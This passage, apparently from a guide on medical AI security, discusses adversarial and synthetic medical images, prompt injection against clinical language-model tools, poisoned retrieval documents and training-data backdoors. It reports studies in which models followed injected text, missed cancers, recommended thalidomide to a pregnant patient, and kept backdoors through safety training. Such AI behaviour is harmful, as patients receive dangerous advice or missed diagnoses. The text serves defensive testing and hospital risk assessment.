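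Even the best result would be of little use for routine screening. Before training, the radiologist who achieved it recognized 71% of altered images and wrongly suspected 6% of real ones. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were altered, about 99% of the images she suspected would be real.

The study can't show how many cancers radiologists would have missed in a clinic, because the test differed from their ordinary work. The images had a lower resolution than the originals, and the radiologists had to judge whether the images were real, not whether the woman had cancer. In a clinic, they can also consult earlier scans and the patient's notes, and a tumour that vanishes between two examinations should make them suspicious.

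### Medical models that combine images and language

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer, such as a description of a scan. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models with 1,000 altered images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs. The changes left the area that mattered for the diagnosis, such as a lesion, untouched.

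In one example, altering the image changed the model's output from a possible mole-like growth to a suggestion of malignant melanoma. In another, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

Another language model scored each attack, giving higher scores when key diagnostic details had changed but the answer still fitted the type of scan. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for QwenVL, both general models, and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. It was lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.46 to 0.48 in different parts of the paper, and for the medical model MedVLM-R1, at 0.39. These scores don't measure the share of patients who would receive a wrong diagnosis.

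The paper's figures for GPT-5 are harder to trust. In the text, the strongest competing attack has a combined score of 0.225 for success and image quality, but the results table lists one at 0.33. The text also gives the new attack the same combined score, 0.408, on GPT-5 and Gemini. The new attack may still outperform the others on GPT-5, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the reported margin.

Gemini and MedVLM-R1 had lower scores, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models designed to reason before they answer resist attacks better. Six models are too few to establish this, since they also differ in size, training data and image processing.

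Smaller changes to the image made the attacks much less effective. The main tests let each pixel change by up to about 6% of the brightness range, much more than in the transfer study. For QwenVL, the attack score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when the team halved this limit, and to 0.43 when they halved it again.

The paper concludes that the altered images could deceive human experts, but its evidence for this is weak. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated a sample of images for quality and for the effect on the answers. They rated this attack's images as better preserved than those from two competing attacks. These ratings don't show whether experienced radiologists would notice the change during their work.

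Prompt injection through text in an image needs separate tests.

### Radiologists and synthetic X-rays

An attacker may not need a real scan. In a 2026 study, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them real and half made by AI. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes two separate sets of images. One mixed real X-rays of various body parts with images from ChatGPT. The other contained chest X-rays, with the synthetic ones made by RoentGen, a generator developed at Stanford.

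The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they judged 75% of the ChatGPT set correctly (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%). For the RoentGen set, Tordjman (2026) reports 70% (62% to 78%). The press release presents the second interval as the range of individual radiologists' scores, which would make their scores look more alike than the study showed. Guessing would give about 50%, so the radiologists could see some differences but still made many mistakes.

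Language models did not reliably detect the synthetic images either. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and GPT-5 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick was right only 59% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o missed some of the synthetic images in this set even though it had made them. A detector that recognizes images from one generator may do badly on images from another.

Years of experience again made no measurable difference, although bone and joint specialists did better than other radiologists. The synthetic images often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fracture lines. These signs could help with training now, but images from a better generator might not show them.

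Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warns that someone could use an invented fracture in a lawsuit, or that hackers could insert synthetic images into a hospital's records. The study measured only whether people and models could recognize such images, not whether a false X-ray would get past a hospital's other checks or change a patient's treatment. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, so comparing an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones could expose some forgeries.

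### How to set up a test

A hospital with dozens of image models needs to decide which to test first. Bortsova and colleagues suggest asking whether users have a reason to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input without anyone noticing. If both answers are yes and the model strongly affects treatment or payment, it deserves a thorough test.

The team then writes a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. When the transfer study appeared in 2021, its authors knew of no published study of attacks on medical image models that included an explicit threat model. Without one, a claim that an image model resists attacks is hard to check because nobody knows which attacks the claim covers.

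For a cancer classifier, two threat models might look like this:

| | Outside intruder | Clinic paid for each procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Make one patient's cancer look normal | Make harmless lesions look malignant |
| Can alter | Files in the image archive | Its own images, before it sends them |
| Knows about the model | Perhaps the product's name and design | Its answers to the clinic's earlier images |
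| Who else sees the image | A radiologist | Possibly nobody |
| Harm to measure | Cancers that both model and radiologist miss | Unnecessary procedures |

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't submit images to the target model and learn from its outputs. Their results may therefore underestimate what the clinic in the right-hand column could do.

The team next decides how large a change to allow. If the limit is too low, the model will look safer than it is, and if it is too high, the images will look obviously wrong. The right limit depends on the kind of image. In the transfer study, changes of 1% of the brightness range were almost invisible in retinal and lymph-node images but faintly visible in chest X-rays. The researchers judged this mostly by eye and recommend a blinded study with medical experts instead. Testing randomly shuffled changes of the same size also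 helps show how much of the damage comes from ordinary noise.

A thorough test simulates attackers who know different amounts about the model. An attack with full access to the model and its defences estimates the worst case, while an attack developed on a substitute model may be closer to what an outsider could do. For a commercial product, the hospital may have to ask the vendor for the full-access test. If the full-access attack does less damage than the one developed on a substitute, the team probably made a mistake in the test.

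The result should show what could happen to patients. Suppose a team alters 100 scans whose cancers the model normally detects, and the model misses 60 of them. If the model alone decides who gets further tests, all 60 patients are at risk. If a radiologist also reads every scan and finds 85% of the cancers the model missed, 9 patients remain at risk. This assumes that the model's answer doesn't influence the radiologist. Automation bias would increase the number of patients at risk.

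To avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks, the team should start with images that the model classifies correctly, as the Pittsburgh researchers did. A small test can't show that a model is safe. Even if none of 100 altered scans misleads the model, the true rate at which such scans mislead it could still be as high as about 3%, and an attacker could choose the scans that are easiest to alter.

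### Defences and attackers who know about them

In adversarial training, developers alter training images, keep the correct diagnoses, and train the model until it gives the right answers despite the changes. This can make attacks harder, but a model trained against one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. Finlayson and colleagues reported in March 2018 that recent leading defences for everyday photographs still left accuracy at only 27.9% when the attacker had access to the model and 46.7% when the attacker didn't.

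Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer, and adversarial training lowers sensitivity from 90% to 87%. The model then misses three more cancers, whether or not anyone attacks it. If a missed cancer does the same harm in either case, the training is worthwhile only if it prevents attacks from causing more than three missed cancers in those 10,000 scans. That seems unlikely for a model that is hard for attackers to reach and whose scans a radiologist also reads. The balance could be different for a model that decides insurance payments.

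Input filtering is meant to remove the pattern before the image reaches the model, for example by compressing the image or adding random noise. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the attack score for QwenVL fell from 0.75 in the main results to about 0.51 with filtering, and the score for BioMedLlama-Vision fell from 0.68 to about 0.32, but many attacks still worked.

Filters that smooth away faint patterns can also remove medical detail. In the Pittsburgh mammograms, 27% of the cancers appeared as calcifications, which can be tiny specks that a filter might blur. A hospital therefore has to measure the filtered model's sensitivity on ordinary scans, separately for small findings.

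Attack detectors check an image for signs of tampering without changing it. Some look for unusual activity inside the network, and others check whether the model is unusually uncertain. Because real attacks are probably rare, a detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. It also has to tolerate harmless drift, such as image changes caused by a new scanner.

All these defences tend to look better in tests where the attacker doesn't know about them. An attacker who does can look for a change that both misleads the model and gets past the defence. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, adapted their attacks in this way and defeated all five published medical-imaging defences they tried, including detectors, adversarial training and noise removal. They recommend better system security and digital signatures that reveal whether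 an image has changed.

A vendor's report that its product blocks standard attacks is weak evidence, as the five failures show, though they don't prove that every defence will fail. The hospital should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get around it. A partial defence can still be worth having if it is cheap and doesn't reduce accuracy, because it makes an attack harder.

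A radiologist who reads the scan independently provides a different kind of protection. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* argues that experts may easily catch attacks that use invisible noise, because the model's answer won't match what they see. The study didn't test this, and an independent reading is least likely to help in borderline cases, where experts already disagree. It also can't help if no clinician looks at the image, and in April 2018, US regulators announced that they had authorized the first image-based AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

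### Why not simply falsify the record?

Anyone who can alter a scan may have easier ways to cause harm or commit fraud. An intruder could delete the scan, swap it for another patient's or change the radiologist's report. A dishonest doctor could enter a false diagnosis code. None of this requires a substitute model or knowledge of machine learning, so a hospital might reasonably spend its money on ordinary security first.

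One reply is that simple falsification is easier to detect. Staff will probably notice a missing scan and repeat it. Software can compare a swapped image with the patient's earlier ones or search the archive for duplicates. Finlayson and colleagues point out that these checks don't catch an adversarial example, because it is still an image of the right patient. Bortsova and colleagues similarly argue that, in billing, altered images could be harder to detect than altered diagnosis codes. Neither paper tested this against real fraud investigators.

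The fraud argument also depends on who controls each part of the process. Suppose a doctor sends photographs to an insurer's model, and the insurer pays only if the model's output matches the diagnosis on the claim. The doctor can write any diagnosis and alter the photograph, but can't change the model or edit its output directly. A false record alone would not get the claim paid, so a doctor committing fraud would also have a reason to alter the photograph.

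The objection is much stronger for an intruder inside a hospital's archive. If a radiologist reads every scan, an invisible pattern would mislead only the model, while a removed tumour or a false report could mislead the radiologist too. Levy and colleagues suggest that criminals could alter an unknown number of scans and demand a ransom to undo the damage. Doctors would no longer know which scans to trust, so the threat wouldn't depend on a weakness in any AI model.

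Hospitals can prioritize tests with invisible image changes for models whose output triggers a payment or treatment without a clinician reading the image, especially if the images come from someone who benefits from the result. For most other image models, controlling who can write to the image archive will probably protect patients more than making the classifier harder to mislead.

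## Testing language-model tools against hidden instructions

Prompt injection can mislead a language model with just an ordinary sentence in a referral letter, whereas misleading an image classifier with a faint pattern takes software and some knowledge of the classifier. A team can test for prompt injection by planting text in copies of records, running the tool on them and counting how often its answer or action changes.

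### Why a language model can't reliably separate data from instructions

A language model splits the combined text of its instructions, the user's question and a letter into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is:

P(next token | instructions, question, letter)

A language model processes the text of a letter in the same calculation as its instructions. A developer can label the letter as data, but the label is only more tokens. It makes the model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in the letter, but the model may still follow it.

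Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

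A defence that stops 99% of attempts can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Where outside text enters a clinical tool

| Text | Who could alter it | What the tool does | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's message | The patient, or malicious code in the patient's browser | Gives advice or drafts a reply | Unsafe treatment advice |
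| Referral letter | Another clinic, or someone posing as one | Summarizes the record | A missing allergy |
| Progress note copied from another system | Anyone who can edit the original | Suggests a diagnosis | A false diagnosis |
| Text inside a scan | An outside imaging centre, or anyone who handles the file | Describes the scan | A missed tumour |
| Retrieved guideline | Anyone who can edit the document collection | Answers a clinical question | A wrong dose |

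The last route exists because many tools search a collection of documents before they answer and add the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This method lets a hospital supply current guidelines without retraining the model, but a false document in the collection can influence any answer for which the tool retrieves it.

### Hidden text in cancer images

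*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. The researchers injected text meant to make the model report that the organ was healthy. They put it in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

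The team made 594 attacks on four models and compared the share of cancers missed with and without them:

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text too faint or small for people to notice easily worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the miss rate was 58% with obvious text and 33% with faint text.

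The attacks clearly changed the answers, but the percentages are a poor guide to how many cancers a hospital would miss. The 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, about 33 times each. The researchers had chosen images in which the cancer looked highly suspicious, yet the models missed 17% to 41% of them even without an attack. None of the images showed a healthy patient, so a model that always reported cancer would have scored perfectly.

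### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and language models. They wrote 12 scenarios and tested them on three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without, for 108 conversations in each condition.

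Each conversation had six turns. The software added the injected text to the patient's message at the third turn, and the researchers checked at the fourth whether the model recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment. The models did so in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked conversation, and Claude in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models were still giving the bad advice in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

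The attacks varied widely in potential harm. Some promoted red ginseng to patients with high blood pressure, while others promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations with "extremely high" potential harm and 42 of 45 with "high" potential harm. These two results may be swapped, because the paper lists five "extremely high" harm scenarios, which would make 45 conversations, but both rates are above 90%.

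In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time simulating malicious code in the patient's browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in 5 of 5 attacked conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in 4 of 5. No model recommended it in the control conversations. The larger models were therefore vulnerable too, but five conversations per model are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A result of 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%.

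The browser attack also requires a lot of access. Someone who can change what the patient sends could probably change the answer on the patient's screen too, without involving the model. A hospital would learn more about its own risk by testing the tool with hidden instructions in incoming letters and documents, because an attacker can write those without access to the hospital's computers.

### Why attack success and clinical harm diverge

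An attack can change a model's answer without putting a patient in much danger, for example by making the model cite the wrong source. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much harm the answer could do. Of its 9,697 cases, 8,471 are ordinary or borderline questions without an attack, 644 have an injected instruction in the user's question, and 582 have one in a retrieved document.

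A language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, acted as judge and scored each answer for potential harm from 0 to 4. The paper counts an attack as successful if the score is at least 2, and as a severe harm event if it is at least 3. The researchers tested 13 open models, four of which appear here without any added defence:

| Model | In the question: success | In the question: severe harm | In a document: success | In a document: severe harm |
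| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Most successful attacks that placed the injection in the question received severe harm scores, because the answers often contained a specific dangerous decision about treatment, dose or urgency. Injections in documents more often changed how the model framed or cited the evidence, which the judge scored as moderate harm.

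With poisoned documents, Llama gave almost five times as many severely harmful answers as Qwen, although the attacks succeeded at similar rates (59.4% for Llama and 53.1% for Qwen). A defence can also prevent many moderate errors but leave the dangerous ones, so a hospital should report moderate and dangerous errors separately.

These percentages come from only 67 attacks in questions and 64 in documents, so Qwen's 7.8% represents five answers. Qwen-2.5-72B also judged its own answers and had helped build the benchmark. A second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, ranked the 13 models similarly, but a third judge agreed much less about severe harm from attacks in documents.

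The scoring may also exaggerate the harm, because the software could not read 27% of the judge's verdicts across all the tests and counted each as the worst outcome. Lee, Jang and Choi advise caution about the absolute rates.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval collection

Every document attack in MPIB starts with the poisoned document already in the model's input. In a hospital, the search software would have to retrieve it first. If it did so for one question in 1,000, and the model then gave a severely harmful answer 37.5% of the time, about four in every 10,000 questions would get one. The risk would be much higher for patients with the condition the document describes.

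Altering a few of the documents a language-model tool retrieves can make it less accurate. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered less than 1% of a collection of medical images and reports. With one search method, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays from about 90% to 78%. Its accuracy was 67% without any retrieved documents, so the poisoned collection still helped on average. Overall accuracy could therefore look acceptable while the altered entries caused errors. Removing those entries repairs the tool without the retraining that corrupted training data would require.

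### False notes that contain no instruction

Injected text can present a false clinical opinion instead of giving an order, which makes it look like an ordinary doctor's note. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a case in which a language-model system correctly recommended preventive medicine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added one false note that claimed specialist support, the system recommended only reassurance and follow-up.

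The system was "multi-agent", meaning that several copies of a model act as clinicians and discuss a case. The researchers tested whether the copies would catch each other's mistakes, using 591 medical exam questions and eight kinds of injected text. Two kinds were instructions and six were attempts at persuasion. The researchers counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted.

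With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 28.7% of cases for a single model and 26.8% for a team. With Llama-3.3-70B, the team did worse, at 60.9% compared with 52.2% for the single model. All the agents read the same false note, so discussion often led them to agree on the same mistake.

Tests of commercial flagship models released in 2026 are scarce, and there seems to be no published medical test of hidden commands on one. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, but it studies misleading medical context rather than hidden commands. It reports that false hints reduced the models' accuracy well below normal, especially when the hints named a wrong answer. Its questions came from MedMisBench, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), which also studies misleading context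 rather than hidden commands.

True hints raised every model's accuracy above 88% in the GPT-5.4 study. A tool that ignored all outside opinions would be harder to mislead, but it would lose useful information from other doctors.

### How to test a hospital's own tool

The team can start by testing invented patient records in a copy of the system that can't send messages or place orders. It runs each record in three versions: unchanged, with a false statement added, and with a true statement added in the same style. The unchanged version shows which errors the tool makes anyway, and the version with the true statement shows whether a defence also discards correct information.

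Suppose the tool answers correctly for 90 of 100 unchanged records, and 18 of those 90 answers become wrong after the injection. The attack success rate is 18/90, or 20%. A clinician then judges how each wrong answer could harm a patient. If 15 of them are badly worded summaries and 3 leave out a serious allergy, those 3 should count most in deciding whether to use the tool.

The test should cover every route by which outside text can enter the tool. It should record both what the tool writes and what it does, because the two may differ. A chatbot may write that it has changed a dose when it has no access to the prescribing system, or it may place an order in the background while giving a harmless-looking answer. The team should repeat the test after the vendor updates the model, because the new version may respond differently to the same text.

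### Separating sources and filtering text

The simplest defence marks outside text as data or warns the model not to follow instructions in it. Filters go further and try to find the injected text. Sakib and colleagues compared several such methods with one of their own. The figures are attack success rates for the same multi-agent system with two different models:

| Defence | With Qwen | With Llama |
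| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking opinions against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers didn't help, and the warning helped only with Qwen. PromptArmor stopped many attacks in this test but detected none of the false texts from MedMisBench or MPIB, which use persuasion rather than commands. Attacks still succeeded 54.7% of the time against a version of Llama trained to resist injections, and the system's accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

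The last method in the table separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from opinions, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If an opinion supports the system's answer, a model checks every opinion against the findings alone. The software deletes the opinions that fail, and the system answers again. A model that had followed an injection rejected the injected text 84% to 89% of the time when the researchers asked it to check the text this way.

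This method barely changed accuracy on records without an attack, but it sometimes removed correct opinions that the model couldn't confirm. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the method, but only to 52% with it. An attacker who could see the answers and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The method also can't detect a false laboratory value, because it relies on the findings being true. The researchers tested it on exam questions and benchmark texts, which are shorter and tidier than real patient records.

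Using a second model to detect hidden malicious instructions is not reliable. Clusmann and colleagues tested this defense and, separately, told the models to answer ethically. Neither approach worked for three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Limiting what the tool can do

Ordinary software can restrict a tool's actions even when injected text has misled the model. David C recommends a rule, taken from a public developer discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who writes to a hospital can't order drugs or open other patients' records, so a tool that reads the stranger's letter shouldn't be able to either.

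A tool that needs both abilities can work in two steps. One model reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the drug name and dose. Separate software checks the form and passes only permitted values to the prescribing system. The letter can still lead to a wrong value in a field, but it can't trigger an action that the form doesn't include.

Limiting a tool to the current patient's record also protects privacy, because the tool can't reveal anyone else's. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that an injection could expose confidential data if a poorly secured tool can reach many patients' records.

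The main weakness of this defence is that a tool with no power to act can still cause harm through its output. A summary tool can leave out an allergy, and a doctor who trusts the summary may then prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

### Checking outputs against fixed rules

A hospital can also check the model's answer with rules that don't depend on a language model. For example, software could block any recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant patient. This would have stopped the unsafe advice in the flagship test if the software recognized the drug's name and read the pregnancy status from a reliable field in the record.

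Rules work best for errors that someone can list in advance. A rule can require a summary to include every entry in the allergy field, or reject a dose above the maximum. A rule for the newborn exposed to HIV is much harder to write. Reassurance and follow-up are right for many other babies, so the rule would have to identify the exposure and require the preventive medicine.

None of the medical experiments above measured how many attacks such rules would stop. A hospital could measure this by running its rules on the wrong answers from its own test. It should also run them on ordinary answers, since rules that block too much good advice will cause alert fatigue.

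### Asking a clinician to confirm

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that experts check highly critical decisions. Such checks are probably the best protection against an obviously dangerous answer, but they didn't test how often clinicians would notice errors. Lee, Jun and colleagues warn that injected recommendations are hard to distinguish from the model's normal advice. Automation bias could make clinicians even less likely to question them.

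A clinician who sees only the summary can't notice that an allergy is missing. Checking the original record can reveal the omission but takes time. If a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month and each check takes three minutes, the checks will take 500 hours a month. The hospital could require full checks only before high-risk actions, such as starting a new drug. It could also show the source beside each statement in the summary to make other checks quicker.

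Monitoring can help catch what clinicians miss. David C suggests searching the tool's logs for failed attempts to use other software, because attackers often need several tries. The logs would also help the hospital find other patients whose records contain the same hidden instructions.

### Doctronic's public chatbot and Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs a public medical chatbot and a separate pilot in Utah that renews prescriptions. In January 2026, Mindgard, a security company that sells tools for testing AI systems, got the public chatbot to give unsafe medical guidance, including a wrong dose of an opioid painkiller. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* first reported this.

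Doctronic and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the public chatbot was not the restricted renewal system. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, the company says the Utah system can renew only existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs and can't change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The system checks prescriptions and doses against outside databases and sends unusual cases to a doctor.

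If these restrictions work as described, the opioid advice could not have become a prescription in Utah. Mindgard's test therefore showed a vulnerability in the public chatbot, not harm to a patient in the pilot. But the description comes from the company and the state office that approved the project. Mindgard's founder told MedCity News that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

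The reply also doesn't settle whether someone could renew a permitted drug that is no longer suitable, for instance because the patient has developed a side effect that makes it dangerous. The chatbot asks about medical history, so a false or manipulated answer could affect whether the case goes to a doctor. The company says it checks for drug interactions, but a fixed list of drugs can't reveal a new symptom.

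Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These early figures don't measure resistance to attacks. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still checking every renewal in July 2026, but that the company expected to move to full automation soon. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the plan is for a doctor to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before renewals become automatic. Once those reviews end, safety will depend much more on the fixed rules and on whether the system sends the right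 cases to a doctor. An independent team could test both beforehand by attacking a copy of the restricted system.

Utah's AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. Access could help the system find a reason not to renew a drug, such as a recent kidney test result, but it could also expose the model to letters and notes from many more authors. Supplying only structured fields, such as test results and allergies, would keep much of the benefit and leave fewer places to hide an instruction.

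## Protecting training data and the route from record to model

Corrupted training data has a more lasting effect than a hidden instruction, which misleads a language model only while it is in the text the model is reading. A model trained on false records keeps the error even after someone deletes those records. A hospital therefore has to protect both the records used to train a model and the route by which each new measurement reaches it.

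### How poisoning works and why an ordinary test misses it

Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to 250 chest X-rays that show pneumonia, labels them all "normal" and gets them into a training set. No other X-rays in the set have the mark, so it always appears with the label "normal", and the model learns to rely on it. The finished model reads ordinary X-rays correctly but reports any X-ray with the mark as normal. Researchers call this hidden rule a backdoor and the mark its trigger.

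An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the backdoor if the trigger is rare. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary images and wrong on every marked image, and 10 of 10,000 test images are marked, its accuracy is 89.9% instead of 90%. The test data can also contain some of the false labels, because developers often set aside part of the same collection for testing. The test then counts wrong answers that match those labels as correct.

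### The claim that 100 to 500 examples are enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a health-care model, however large its training set. Typically, at least 60% of inputs with the trigger produced the output the attacker wanted.

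The review's claim is based mostly on non-medical experiments, and the review included no attacks of its own on medical systems. The evidence for image classifiers comes largely from laboratory tests on standard collections of everyday photographs, plus some medical images, and the evidence for language models comes from general language tasks.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the size of the training set doesn't matter. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

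The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This is strong evidence for that kind of attack, but making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it produce a convincing wrong diagnosis. The number of documents probably stayed constant because clean text never contained the trigger and so never contradicted the poisoned text. In some medical attacks, correct examples would contradict the false ones. If an attacker mislabels 250 X-rays of older women with pneumonia, the training set may also contain 5,000 correctly labelled ones. A larger set would contain still more, so the attacker would probably need more false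 examples.

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical scenarios, the first of which has this weakness. In it, 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make a classifier miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients. Other scenarios involve organ allocation, ventilator triage and a poisoned model from a vendor. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors with scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software then writes into the medical records.

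The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. Their estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning is also expert judgement, since they had no real cases to measure.

### Medical misinformation and poisoned fine-tuning

A language model can learn false medical claims without any trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues, in which a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks.

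Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, gives an attacker another opportunity. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes an experiment with 1,200 hospital discharge notes. The researchers used 1,000 notes for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned one version of each model on normal answers and another on harmful ones, then compared their recommendations:

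| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The paper calls the effect on general medical benchmarks negligible, which is slightly too strong. On PubMedQA, the GPT-4o version that recommended dangerous drugs scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart, a gap of about three standard errors. But a hospital would not have a clean version to compare it with, and the score alone wouldn't look suspicious, since another clean version scored 61.6%.

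This attack needed far more poisoned data than the backdoor experiments did. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The total number of examples was limited, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share mattered. Either way, the attack is more plausible from someone who fine-tunes and distributes a whole model than from an employee who slips in a few records.

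The researchers looked for ways to detect the poisoning. Fine-tuning on harmful answers produced larger weights, but a hospital would again need a clean version of the model for comparison. Rewording the questions cut the attack success rate by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama. When the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions, rewording cut the rate by only 10% for GPT-4o and didn't help at all for Llama.

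Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. However, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites research from the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the three main kinds of safety training.

### Why retraining opens a new way in

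False records can't change a deployed model unless someone updates it. Retraining to correct drift uses recent records, so it gives everyone who can write those records some influence over the model. Retraining sets are also often small. If 250 records are false, they make up 0.025% of a set of a million records but 5% of a set of 5,000 recent admissions.

Before retraining, the team should know which system, period and user account each record came from. If a source is compromised, the team can then remove all its records and retrain the model, a step the AEGIS sepsis experiment did not include. Old archives often lack this information about a record's origin, and a record can be false even when its history is complete.

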